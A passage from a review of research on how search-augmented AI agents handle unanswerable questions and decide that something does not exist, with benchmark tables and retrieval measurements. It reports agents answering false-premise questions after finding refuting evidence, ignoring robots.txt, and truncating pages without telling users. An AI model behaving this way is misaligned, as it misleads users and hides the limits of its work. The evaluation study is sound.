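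It isn't clear whether the learned caution carries over to missing evidence. Yang and colleagues tested the model that Zhang and colleagues had released. In one of their two sets of deleted-evidence questions, the model never explicitly abstained. It gave a wrong answer in 26.8% of runs, and in 59.6% it attempted a fifth search when the limit was four. The model had trained with up to 20 turns, so the four-search limit may have ended runs before it would have abstained. But with eight searches allowed, it still abstained on less than 1% of such questions. It also abstained on about 1% or less of ordinary questions in these tests, far below the 19.2% in its developers' own tests, so some other difference in the set-up may have contributed.

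Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of training may teach the agent to abstain more on subjects where it is weak, such as minority cultures or languages with few written resources, because the reward depends on the model's past success. People who ask about obscure composers would then be told "not enough information" more often than people who ask about Beethoven, even when the information is in the index.

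### Every kind of "unknown" in one category

None of these four studies reports how often agents said they hadn't found something versus how often they said it didn't exist. Chandradevan and colleagues count "unknown" and a fixed list of equivalent phrases as abstention. Zhang and colleagues offer the agent one way to decline, "not enough information". *LiveBrowseComp* has no category for abstention.

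Yang and colleagues accept several phrases as abstention, including "insufficient information", which describes the agent's evidence, and "cannot be determined". Taken literally, "cannot be determined" is a no-answer claim, and it is false when the evidence has only been deleted from the index. An agent that said the place of Holtby's premiere cannot be determined would get the same credit as one that reported having too little information.

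A scorer would most likely count a flat denial such as "There is no second quartet" as a wrong answer, just like a guess such as "Vienna", because it doesn't match the reference answer or resemble "unknown". An honest report can also be counted as wrong. In one deleted-evidence test about the childhood nickname of the American football player Colin Kaepernick, Search-R1 repeated nearly the same query three times and then hedged in free text, which was scored as a wrong answer.

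The rise in abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% therefore shows that three agents guessed less, but not what they would have told a user in full sentences. The rewards have the same limitation, since they teach an agent when to stop answering but score every accepted way of declining equally.

A finer test would need few changes. The researchers could keep the same deletions from the index, ask for replies in full sentences, and have a judge sort them into the four kinds of conclusion. Every question is known to have an answer, so any reply denying that one exists would count as an error without further checking.

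## Experiments with questions that have no answer

An agent could do well in the deletion experiments by never denying that an answer exists. To test whether agents say there is no answer when they should, researchers need questions that really have none. They also need a more reliable way to confirm this than the agent's own failed search.

### Search helps with answers and can weaken refusals

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called OverSearchQA from 594 answerable and 594 unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones are of three kinds:

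- *Answer unknown* (146 questions). These concern future events and unsolved problems, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. The right reply is a no-answer claim.
- *False premise* (192 questions). "How many eggs do tigers lay?" calls for a false-premise claim.
- *Underspecified context* (256 questions). "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. None of the four conclusions fits here, and the agent should ask which one the user means or answer for both.

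The researchers took unanswerable questions from older test sets and matched them with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style. They also removed questions that might have gained an answer. One was about when the character JJ died in the series *Outer Banks*. He was alive when the original compilers marked the question unanswerable, but a later search might have found that he had died. The World Cup question will have the same problem in 2030.

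Nine models answered every question with and without a search tool. The tool searched Wikipedia as of August 2025 and returned three passages per query, and each model could make up to ten queries. The models ranged from small ones such as Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, and all date from 2025 or earlier. A language model judged the replies and gave full marks to a bare "I don't know" on any unanswerable question, so a model didn't have to say what was wrong with the question.

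The table gives average percentages without search, then with it. The last column leaves out one model, Hermes3-3B.

| Kind of question | Answerable ones answered correctly | Unanswerable ones declined | Declined, without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| False premise | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| Underspecified context | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |

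Xie and colleagues report that search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowered abstention by 12.8% in relative terms, or about 13 and 7 percentage points. Most of the fall in abstention comes from Hermes3-3B, a small model whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Among the other eight models, search did not reduce abstention on questions with unknown answers and reduced it by about four points on each of the other kinds. Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. The evidence that search helps with answerable questions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces abstention, especially since a human checker disagreed with the judge on 16 of 100 replies.

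In one published example of the harm, a user asked for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without search, Kimi-K2 explained that no location has ever been confirmed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts favour as the site.

Longer searches give an agent more chances to find a page like that. When the researchers raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

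### What happens when a page says there is no answer

Some retrieved documents are negative evidence, meaning they say that the question is flawed or can't be answered. Xie and colleagues had a language model label every document that six of the agents retrieved, then grouped the unanswerable questions by how much negative evidence each agent had seen.

| Share of retrieved documents with negative evidence | Abstention rate, lowest to highest model |
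|---|---|
| None | 16–20% |
| Some, up to half | 36–57% |
| More than half | 72–84% |
| All | 89–99% |

The pattern doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, because a model probably also recognises a widely debunked myth from its training.

The researchers therefore added negative evidence to the index. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten encyclopedia-style documents of about 100 words, each explaining why the information was unavailable, with reasons such as missing historical records, legal restrictions or disagreement among experts. Average abstention on the unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 53.8%, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 70.9%. Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable, without adding any documents, raised abstention to 60.2% but lowered accuracy to 69.9%.

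The researchers suggest that the added documents ranked too low for the agents to see them, or that ordinary documents outnumbered them. A bigger effect would have had a drawback, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote such documents for the answerable questions, where their claims were false. An agent that gives up whenever it reads that nobody knows the answer can be misled by pages that are mistaken or out of date, so it has to weigh such pages like any other testimony.

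Agents rarely get the chance to use negative evidence. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any, compared with 5% to 8% for answerable ones. Xie and colleagues point out that collections of text overwhelmingly record what people know. Writers seldom bother to deny something unless enough people believe it, and Wikidata's "no value" statements are rare for the same reason. A search is therefore more likely to find a denial that Atlantis existed than a denial that an obscure quartet did.

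Searching more of the web doesn't make up for this shortage. Of the four collections the researchers compared, the live web produced the lowest abstention rate, 46.5%.

### Invented concepts

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on more than 60,000 made-up concepts, which they named by recombining the names of real ones. To make a technical term, their program replaced about half the words of an existing term with words from other terms or with blends of two words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, an institution or a work, the program joined a common frame to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". It then searched a huge collection of text for each name and discarded any that appeared there.

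The researchers tested 21 models, none of which could search. They gave the full set of questions to six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and samples of it to the other 15. Replies that the concept did not exist, that the term was unfamiliar or that more context was needed all counted as abstention and received full marks. Any other reply counted as accepting that the concept existed.

On average, the six models treated the concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The table shows these rates for some of the models on the samples.

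| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Name: does it exist? | Name: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-OSS nearly always doubted a concept when the question invited doubt, but it explained most of the same concepts when the question was worded as if they were real. A search agent could therefore ask itself whether something exists before looking for its date or place.

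A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgment. Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models that, of the six, least often treated nonexistent concepts as real also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Abstentions could also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found specific claims about related concepts in 23, of which 11 included something false or invented.

The researchers also compared the invented concepts with real ones that were very rare in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and sample, abstention rates on invented and rare concepts rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.755, against 0.322 for invented and common ones). Jung and Gonen see this as a reason to use invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones. If a model reacts to a real but obscure quartet much as it reacts to an invented one, a search agent can't use that reaction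 to tell whether a quartet exists.

### The benchmark's own failed search

In PhantomBench, "non-existent" means that an exact search for the name found nothing in Dolma v1.7, a collection of web pages, academic papers, books and other material containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The benchmark's answer key therefore relies on the same inference that a search agent makes when it finds nothing. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of their concepts may exist without appearing in Dolma, and that Dolma can't properly reflect concepts coined after 2023.

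The test is still much stronger than an ordinary web search. It checks the whole collection, so it cannot miss a page because a retriever ranked it too low. Few candidates are likely to be real to begin with, because a program that shuffles words will seldom produce the name of something real. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the candidates were real and that Dolma contained the exact names of 80% of those. By the formula for failed searches, about 0.4% of the remaining concepts would be real, or about 250 out of 60,000. So few errors would hardly affect an average score, although no single label would be certain.

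An agent usually starts from a much higher prior that the thing exists, because the user's question is already some evidence of that. The same empty result therefore gives the agent less reason to conclude that the thing doesn't exist.

The program searched for each name in four styles of capitalisation, but exact matching could still miss a real event that appears under a different word order or in another language. The 2023 cutoff matters most for things that people keep creating. The benchmark contains 4,455 invented conference names and 3,567 invented elections, and a conference founded in 2025 could not have been in the collection.

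Some labels are also doubtful because a phrase can be new and still have a meaning. One published example is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause rashes, so a doctor might use the phrase and colleagues would understand it. A model that confidently explained it as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would be marked as hallucinating, even though the explanation is sensible.

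Jung and Gonen also noticed that recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search the web before answering, and that this often helps them abstain on invented concepts. They think this is probably because the search finds no matches. They give no figures, and warn that searches for rare terms may bring up a few pages and still lead to made-up answers. In languages other than English, a search may find too little and make models abstain on things that exist.

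This observation seems to contradict OverSearchQA, where search made most models abstain less. The difference probably comes from the questions. No page contains the phrase "entermolecule chemistry", but many pages discuss tigers, eggs and Atlantis, and any of them can seem to offer an answer. Search may help an agent notice that a name is unfamiliar but make it harder to notice that a question about a familiar subject rests on a false assumption.

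Even an agent that denies the existence of everything it can't find would get a perfect score on PhantomBench, because the researchers used nearly the same rule to write the answer key.

### Saying what is wrong with the question

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested whether models that decline a question do so for the right reason. Each of its 700 questions takes more than one step and contains a false premise. One asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's freestyle 125 kg gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games in Rio, where no Iranian won that event. The official list of medallists is a complete source, so it could refute the premise.

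The models had no search tool. They chose between three plausible answers and "I do not know", which counted as correct. Those that chose it then had to indicate whether they had been unsure or had thought the question contained false information.

| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Score for giving the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
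| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% |

A bare "I do not know" thus earns full marks in the first task but not in the second. Choosing at random would score 25% in the first task, and four of the six models scored lower than that. The denominator of the second score is unclear, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek score higher there than in the first task. On any plausible reading, though, Claude had spotted the false premise in no more than half the cases where it chose "I do not know". A test that accepts that reply makes Claude look much better at detecting false premises than it was. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

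The answer options create another problem. Even if a model has the information that no Iranian won the event, it has to choose "I do not know", which is inaccurate.

### Knowing when to stop

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that could search. An agent got no marks for a vague refusal, and full marks only if it rejected the question's false premise, pointed out the missing context or recognised that nobody knows the answer.

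The researchers started with unanswerable questions of the three kinds found in OverSearchQA and used links between Wikipedia pages to expand them into 889 longer ones. The part that made a question unanswerable could come at the start, in the middle or at the end. One question concerns the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a sports competition that Eritrea first entered in Sydney. An agent can work out that the competition is the Olympics, but nobody knows the 2050 host, so the agent can't determine the language.

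Ten models answered each question without search and then with a search tool that covered Wikipedia as of 2018. They received no instruction to abstain and could search up to eight times per run. The table shows five of the models. Where a cell has two percentages, the first is without search.

| Model | Named the flaw | Answered as if there were none | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 → 42.9 | 52.9 → 50.6 | 4.6 |
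| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 → 26.8 | 47.4 → 46.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 → 25.2 | 68.8 → 72.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.6 → 17.0 | 64.2 → 35.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 → 16.2 | 47.2 → 26.1 | 54.8 |

Nine of the ten models named the flaw less often when they could search. Much of the fall comes from runs that used all eight searches and ended without a reply, so it is less convincing evidence that search weakens refusals than it first appears. The researchers didn't ask for a final answer in those runs, though a commercial product presumably would. DeepSeek's wrong answers fell by almost half with search, and nobody knows what it would have said if asked for a final answer. GPT-5.4, which almost never ran out of searches, named the flaw only 3.3 points less often.

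The strict marking lowered the models' scores only slightly, because when they declined to answer, they gave the right reason in 85% to 98% of cases. GLM-5.1 did so in 123 of 125. Their main failing was that they seldom declined. They were best at rejecting false premises, where their success rate with search ranged from 17% to 59%, and worst at noticing missing context, where it never exceeded 12%. Every model also did better when the flaw came at the end of the question than when it came earlier and left more of the question to answer.

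Xie, Sun and colleagues also identified when the agent in each completed run had enough evidence to stop. A retrieved text counted as enough evidence if it contradicted the premise, exposed the missing context or established that nobody knew the answer. The agent's own statement of the flaw also counted, even if it came from memory. Sparse results and repeated failed searches did not count, which fits the distinction between a not-found report and the stronger claims.

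According to the published counts, retrieved texts supplied the decisive evidence in 2% to 32% of completed runs, depending on the model, and in about 14% for GPT-5.4. An agent that keeps searching until it finds a page showing that it should stop will therefore usually not find one. Negative evidence was similarly scarce in OverSearchQA.

In 16% to 42% of the runs where a retrieved text supplied evidence that the question was flawed, the agent searched further and then answered as if the question were sound. One question asked for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. After one search, GPT-5.4 had enough evidence to conclude that Isaac Newton had no pop hits, but it kept searching, connected him with the singer Olivia Newton-John, and gave the release date of her song "Magic".

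### What deletion experiments leave out

Deleting answers from a search index can expose an agent that too often claims something doesn't exist, but not one that makes this claim too rarely. An agent that responds to every empty search with "I found nothing" makes no error when the answer has merely been deleted from the index. The same agent would fail the Newton question in HopRefusalBench, because it has a page that refutes the premise and doesn't tell the user. Questions that have no answer can also show whether an agent picks the right objection and how soon it recognises contrary evidence.

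The four benchmarks can't show that a correct denial was justified, because an agent that guesses right scores as well as one with good grounds. Most of the questions are also easier to settle than the one about Holtby. Tigers don't lay eggs and the 2030 World Cup hasn't been played, so an agent can deny that tiger eggs or a 2030 winner exist no matter how thorough its search was. Only PhantomBench consists of cases where the main evidence is that a search found nothing.

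A test could combine the two designs by pairing an invented quartet with a real one whose traces the researchers have deleted from the index. Searches for the two would return similar results, and the agent should report that it found neither. The researchers could then add a complete catalogue of each composer's works. With the catalogues available, the agent should find the real quartet listed and conclude that the invented one does not exist.

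## Measurements: what search tools miss

Unlike a benchmark question, a user's question about an obscure quartet has no answer key, so an agent needs realistic values for d. The four-stage calculation used made-up values. Researchers have measured losses at several of the stages, but no study here follows the same documents through all of them, so their figures can't simply be multiplied.

### Pages the agent cannot read

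Website owners state in a file called robots.txt which crawlers (programs that collect pages) may visit. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 4.0% of the websites examined blocked Googlebot, which gathers pages for Google's index. Slightly more websites blocked the crawlers used for AI search: 6.0% blocked Perplexity's, 6.5% blocked the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, and 6.1% blocked Anthropic's equivalent.

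Other counts look worse. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that over the following six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. That count probably includes crawlers that collect training data, which more site owners refuse. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that by April 2024 such restrictions covered just over 5% of the text in training collections, but more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

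The gaps are also uneven. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that robots.txt rules against AI agents were less common on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites, although the misinformation sites relied relatively more on blocking agents outright. An agent that obeys robots.txt may therefore find a rumour but none of the careful reporting on it.

Some agents don't follow robots.txt. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up their own websites with an unguessable code on each page and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to report the code. The server's log recorded what each service fetched. Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt before reading pages, so a rule in that file does not keep out OpenAI's or xAI's.

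Because the researchers gave each service the page's address, they measured how well it reads a page, whether or not a search would have found it. Several kinds of content never reached the answer:

- No service read text that appears only after the page runs JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive. If a library catalogue loads its records that way, an agent will see a page with no records.
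- OpenAI's service fetched files in some formats and then dropped them.
- xAI's service read only the first 0.5 MB of a page and didn't tell the user. In an alphabetical catalogue of 2 MB it would stop a quarter of the way through, probably before Holtby.
- Anthropic's fetcher gave up after a single server error, even a temporary one that a second attempt might have got past.

The xAI limit matters most for the rule about complete sources. Even when a catalogue is complete for its scope, the agent may have read only part of it, and the agent's copy may not show that the rest is missing.

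Asking again may not help either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and reuse them to answer other people's questions, so answers can reflect an old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. The services also store failed fetches, which can keep a page out of answers after its owner has fixed it. A second user who repeats the question as a check may therefore get the same old copy, so the second search may add little evidence.

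These percentages exclude paywalled articles, database records that appear only after someone fills in a form, and undigitised papers. For a composer like Holtby, those could easily hold most of the evidence. The tests also didn't measure how long a new page takes to enter a search index, which is different from the delay in updating a page.

### Documents the retriever misses

To measure the retriever alone, researchers have to know that the right documents are in the index. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents for 830 difficult questions. Human annotators confirmed that the collection held enough evidence to answer each question. This evidence averaged about six documents per question. The researchers then ran the same agents with different retrievers.

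The table compares BM25, a standard keyword retriever, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a vector retriever. "Evidence found" is the share of the confirmed evidence documents that the agent's searches returned.

| Agent | Accuracy, keyword | Accuracy, vectors | Evidence found, keyword | Evidence found, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
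| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |

GPT-5 gained 14 percentage points when only the retriever changed, so it had been missing available documents with the keyword retriever. Even with the better retriever, it missed about a fifth of the evidence after an average of nearly 22 searches per question. The value of 0.7 used earlier for the retriever's stage falls between GPT-5's two results, but it would be far too high for GPT-4.1.

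The number of searches matters because a single search can miss most of the evidence. When the researchers used the whole question as the query, the vector retriever's top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence, and its top 100 contained 47.7%. Its first thousand results still missed almost a quarter. The keyword retriever's first thousand results contained only 13.7% of the evidence.

When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the confirmed evidence directly, without retrieval, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Annotators checked the questions it missed and found that the documents contained those answers too. GPT-4.1 could therefore usually answer from the evidence, at least when no irrelevant documents were mixed in.

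Part of the loss came from the tool showing the agent only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each document, when the documents averaged more than 5,000 words. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer was not in the first 512 tokens of any document. A tool that let GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, even though the model opened fewer than two per question.

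These questions were designed to be hard and the agents date from 2025, so current products may miss less on everyday searches. But the test is too easy in another respect, because the collection includes only documents that someone could find and open. OpenAI's o3 or a human annotator had already found every evidence document on the web, and the researchers dropped 137 questions for which they couldn't retrieve every cited page.

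### Limits of searching by vector

A vector retriever usually represents each document as one vector and returns the k documents whose vectors score highest against the query's vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if the vectors have too few dimensions, some combinations of k documents can never be the top k results for any query.

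Suppose there are n documents and each vector has m numbers and a length of 1. A query retrieves a set of k documents with margin γ if every document in the set scores at least 2γ above every document outside it. For every possible set of k to be retrievable this way, the following must hold, where C(n, k) is the number of such sets:

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^m

The proof is short:

1. Take two different sets of k documents and the query that retrieves each. Each set contains a document that the other lacks.
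2. The first query must score its own document at least 2γ above the other set's, and the second query must do the reverse. This is possible only if the two queries are at least 2γ apart.
3. Draw a ball of radius γ around every such query. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In m dimensions, the big ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^m times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more queries than that.

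With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, retrieving every possible set of 100 documents from a million requires vectors of at least 425 numbers. For sets of 1,000 from ten billion documents, the minimum is 7,137. The largest vectors in research have about 4,096 numbers, and most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000.

The theorem is weaker evidence against an ordinary search than it may seem, because nobody needs every possible combination of documents and the proof doesn't show which combinations fail. For a single document (k = 1), the same formula requires only ten numbers per vector for a collection of ten billion, so it gives little reason to doubt a search for one page about Holtby's quartet. It is more relevant to a request for every quartet that meets some unusual set of conditions.

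The experiment in the same paper is more worrying, because real retrievers failed on tasks well within the theoretical limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each answered by two documents. The vector retrievers struggled to get 20% of the right documents into their top 100. With only 46 documents, none put both right documents in its top 20 for every query, although vectors of 12 numbers, fitted directly to the answers, can represent every pair.

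BM25 was nearly perfect on the full set because the query and the document used the same word. When the researchers replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 vector retriever's fell by 38.9%. The test is artificial and packs an unusual number of combinations into a few documents, but it shows that the two methods miss different documents. A keyword search can miss a quartet listed under another title, while a vector search might miss a page that contains the exact title.

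### Searching in the wrong languages

Even with a good index and a good retriever, an agent can also search in a language that the documents don't use. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions that require names from at least two languages. One question leads to the town of Čelinac through a church and a person. The benchmark's name list, derived from Wikidata, gives the church's name only in French and the person's only in Serbian. The researchers asked each question in English, in Chinese and in a third language suited to one of its clues.

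Average accuracy among ten current models ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Just 5.8% of the errors that the researchers could classify occurred because the agents searched only in English or in the user's language.

| Where the search went wrong | Share of classifiable errors |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the user's language or fell back on English | 5.8% |
| Switched, but to a language that didn't help | 22.2% |
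| Used some of the necessary languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Used all of them but didn't recover the evidence | 32.3% |
| Had strong evidence of the answer and still got it wrong | 1.9% |

An agent that has searched in several languages hasn't necessarily searched in the right ones. When questions were in the third language, that of one of the clues, missing some of the needed languages accounted for 13.5% of errors, down from about 51% with English or Chinese questions. But searching in unhelpful languages accounted for 34.3%, up from between 14% and 17%. The clue's own language seems to have drawn some agents away from the languages of the other clues.

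The researchers chose questions that need several languages, so the scores don't show how often ordinary searches fail this way. A name missing from the list could also appear in English somewhere on the web. To reduce that risk, the researchers discarded any question whose answer turned up in single-language test searches.

The most useful language for a search about Holtby depends on where people played her music. If the quartet premiered in Prague, one query in Czech may be more useful than ten in English.

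### When the answer is already on the screen

The last loss occurs after the search has succeeded. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 runs in which eight agents gave wrong answers to hard search questions. Annotators assigned each run one main cause, the earliest error that led to its wrong answer.

Only 22.8% of the failures came from what the researchers call a search coverage gap, meaning the agent never looked where the decisive evidence was. More often, the agent mishandled what it found. In 27.2% of the runs it mismanaged the candidate answers, for example by settling too early on one that matched only some of the clues, and in 19.1% it accepted a candidate that broke a condition in the question.

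In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text that the agent had retrieved. In those cases, an agent that reports only that it did not find the answer is still wrong.

These results seem to conflict with BrowseComp-Plus, where a better retriever helped every agent. Part of the difference is that GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when given only relevant documents, while agents in ordinary runs have to pick the evidence out of a lot of other text. The selection of runs may also matter, because Liang and colleagues kept only failures whose cause an annotator could identify from the run's record. A document that the agent never came close to finding may leave no sign in that record, so the true share of coverage gaps could be higher.

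Agents that searched more had fewer coverage gaps. These gaps caused 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that made the fewest tool calls, and 16% to 19% among those that made the most. The correlation across the eight agents was −0.88, but this is a small sample, and all eight were open-weight models (ones that anyone can download). The agents that searched most made more of the other errors, which suggests that a longer search helps only if the agent can keep track of what it finds.

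### Asking an agent for everything

A claim that something does not exist covers everything the agent might have found, so the closest tests are those that ask for complete lists. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 such tasks for *DeepSearchQA*, many of which require every item that meets several conditions. They describe deciding when to stop as perhaps the most critical skill, because an agent has to distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist."

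The best of their agents, Google's Gemini Deep Research, gave exactly the right answer in 66.1% of tasks. In another 10.3%, it found every correct item but also included wrong ones. In the remaining 24% or so, it missed at least one correct item. Its average F1 score was higher, at 81.9%, because a nearly complete list still scores well. Gupta and colleagues found that the missing items tended to be obscure, and those are the ones users are most likely to need a search to find.

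In one failed search, GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently held all the data it needed, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Gemini's agent kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer.

People also struggle to know when to stop searching. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot question about whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show. One annotator concluded that KAF never had. Another found a short series, and a more systematic check later found several longer ones. If the first annotator's answer had gone into an answer key, an agent that found the shows would have lost marks for a correct answer.

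Wu and colleagues avoid this problem with a puzzle. For example, they give the agent an artist and an MD5 hash (a string of characters that a standard formula computes from any text) and ask which of the artist's song titles produces that hash. Checking one title is easy, but no search engine can look up a song by its hash, so the agent has to list the artist's songs and test them one by one.

If an agent searches a list of N songs and tests T of them in no particular order, its chance of having tested the right one is T/N, which is the detection probability d. Suppose someone turns over 40 of the 52 cards in a pack that may or may not include the ace of spades. If they don't find the ace, a 50% belief that the pack includes it falls to about 19%. This calculation depends on knowing the total number of cards, but an agent on the open web rarely knows N, only T.

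Given four attempts at each puzzle, GPT-5, the best model overall, solved 47.5% of the medium puzzles, 32.7% of the hard ones and 20.0% of the hardest at least once. It averaged more than 100 page visits per attempt on the medium puzzles. The scores may understate how much it found, because a tiny difference in how a page spells a title changes the hash completely. Even so, an agent that visits 100 pages can easily miss a song that exists.

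### Estimating what two searches missed

An agent that doesn't know N can sometimes estimate it from the overlap between two searches. This is capture–recapture, the method behind the earlier comparison of two catalogues. If the first search finds a relevant documents, the second finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / c

Suppose a user wants every review of Holtby's music. A keyword search finds 60 and a vector search finds 50, of which 40 are in both. The formula gives a total of 75. Together the searches found 70, so about five are missing.

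Two searches are seldom as independent as the method assumes. Both tend to find the same prominent pages and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The method can estimate only the number of documents that each search had some chance of finding. Suppose another 25 reviews are in newspapers that neither index contains. The searches would still return 60 and 50 reviews, with 40 in common, and the estimate would still be 75, although the true total was 100.

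Searches that cover different material cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If an English search finds 60 reviews, a Czech search finds 50, and only five are in both, the formula estimates a total of 600. But the overlap is probably small because few reviews appear in both languages.

When both searches find nothing, the method gives no estimate because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. An agent could use overlap to judge how well its tools find reviews of other minor composers and assume that reviews of Holtby are equally easy to find. Its conclusion about Holtby would then depend mostly on that assumption.

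### Sampling what nobody has read

Lawyers who must hand over every relevant document in a case face a similar problem. They may use software to pick out the likely ones, which leaves a large pile that no one has read. They then draw a random sample from that pile, read it, and count the relevant documents the software missed.

Suppose the pile contains 100,000 documents and a sample of 300 contains no relevant ones. If a share r of the pile were relevant, the chance of this result would be about (1 − r)^300. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest share that the sample leaves reasonably open:

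(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. For any fairly large sample with no hits, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. Here the limit is 1%, or 1,000 documents. The sample can't rule out just under 1,000 relevant documents in the pile, though it doesn't show that there are that many.

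Lowering the limit soon requires much more reading. For each number of relevant documents on the left, the table shows how many of the 100,000 documents someone would have to read to have a 95% chance of finding at least one relevant document. Reading that many and finding none is evidence that the pile holds fewer relevant documents than the number on the left.

| Relevant documents in the pile | Documents to read |
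|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every relevant document in the sample. If the reader recognises only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 1,250 documents. If an agent reads the sample in place of a lawyer, someone should first test how often it misses relevant documents.

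This method works for a closed collection, such as a company's files, where an agent can list every document and sample them at random. It doesn't work on the open web, because a search tool returns only what it ranks highest. Results 31 to 330 aren't a random sample of the pages the agent hasn't seen, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them, though reading them may well turn up something useful.

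Even where sampling works, it is far better at showing that a search found most of the relevant documents than at showing that none exist. If the software had already found 9,000 relevant documents, and sampling put an upper limit of 1,000 on those left in the unread pile, the lawyers would have at least 90% of the total. But if the pile contained one particular letter they were looking for, a sample of 300 would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. Not finding the letter in the sample would therefore lower the estimated chance that it is in the pile only from, say, 50% to 49.9%.

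## Cases from use: a denied event and problems listed as open

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a web search is to find an obscure quartet. It was far easier to find evidence that United States forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. News reports and videos were online that morning, but ChatGPT told people who asked about the raid that it hadn't happened.

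### A denial without a proper search

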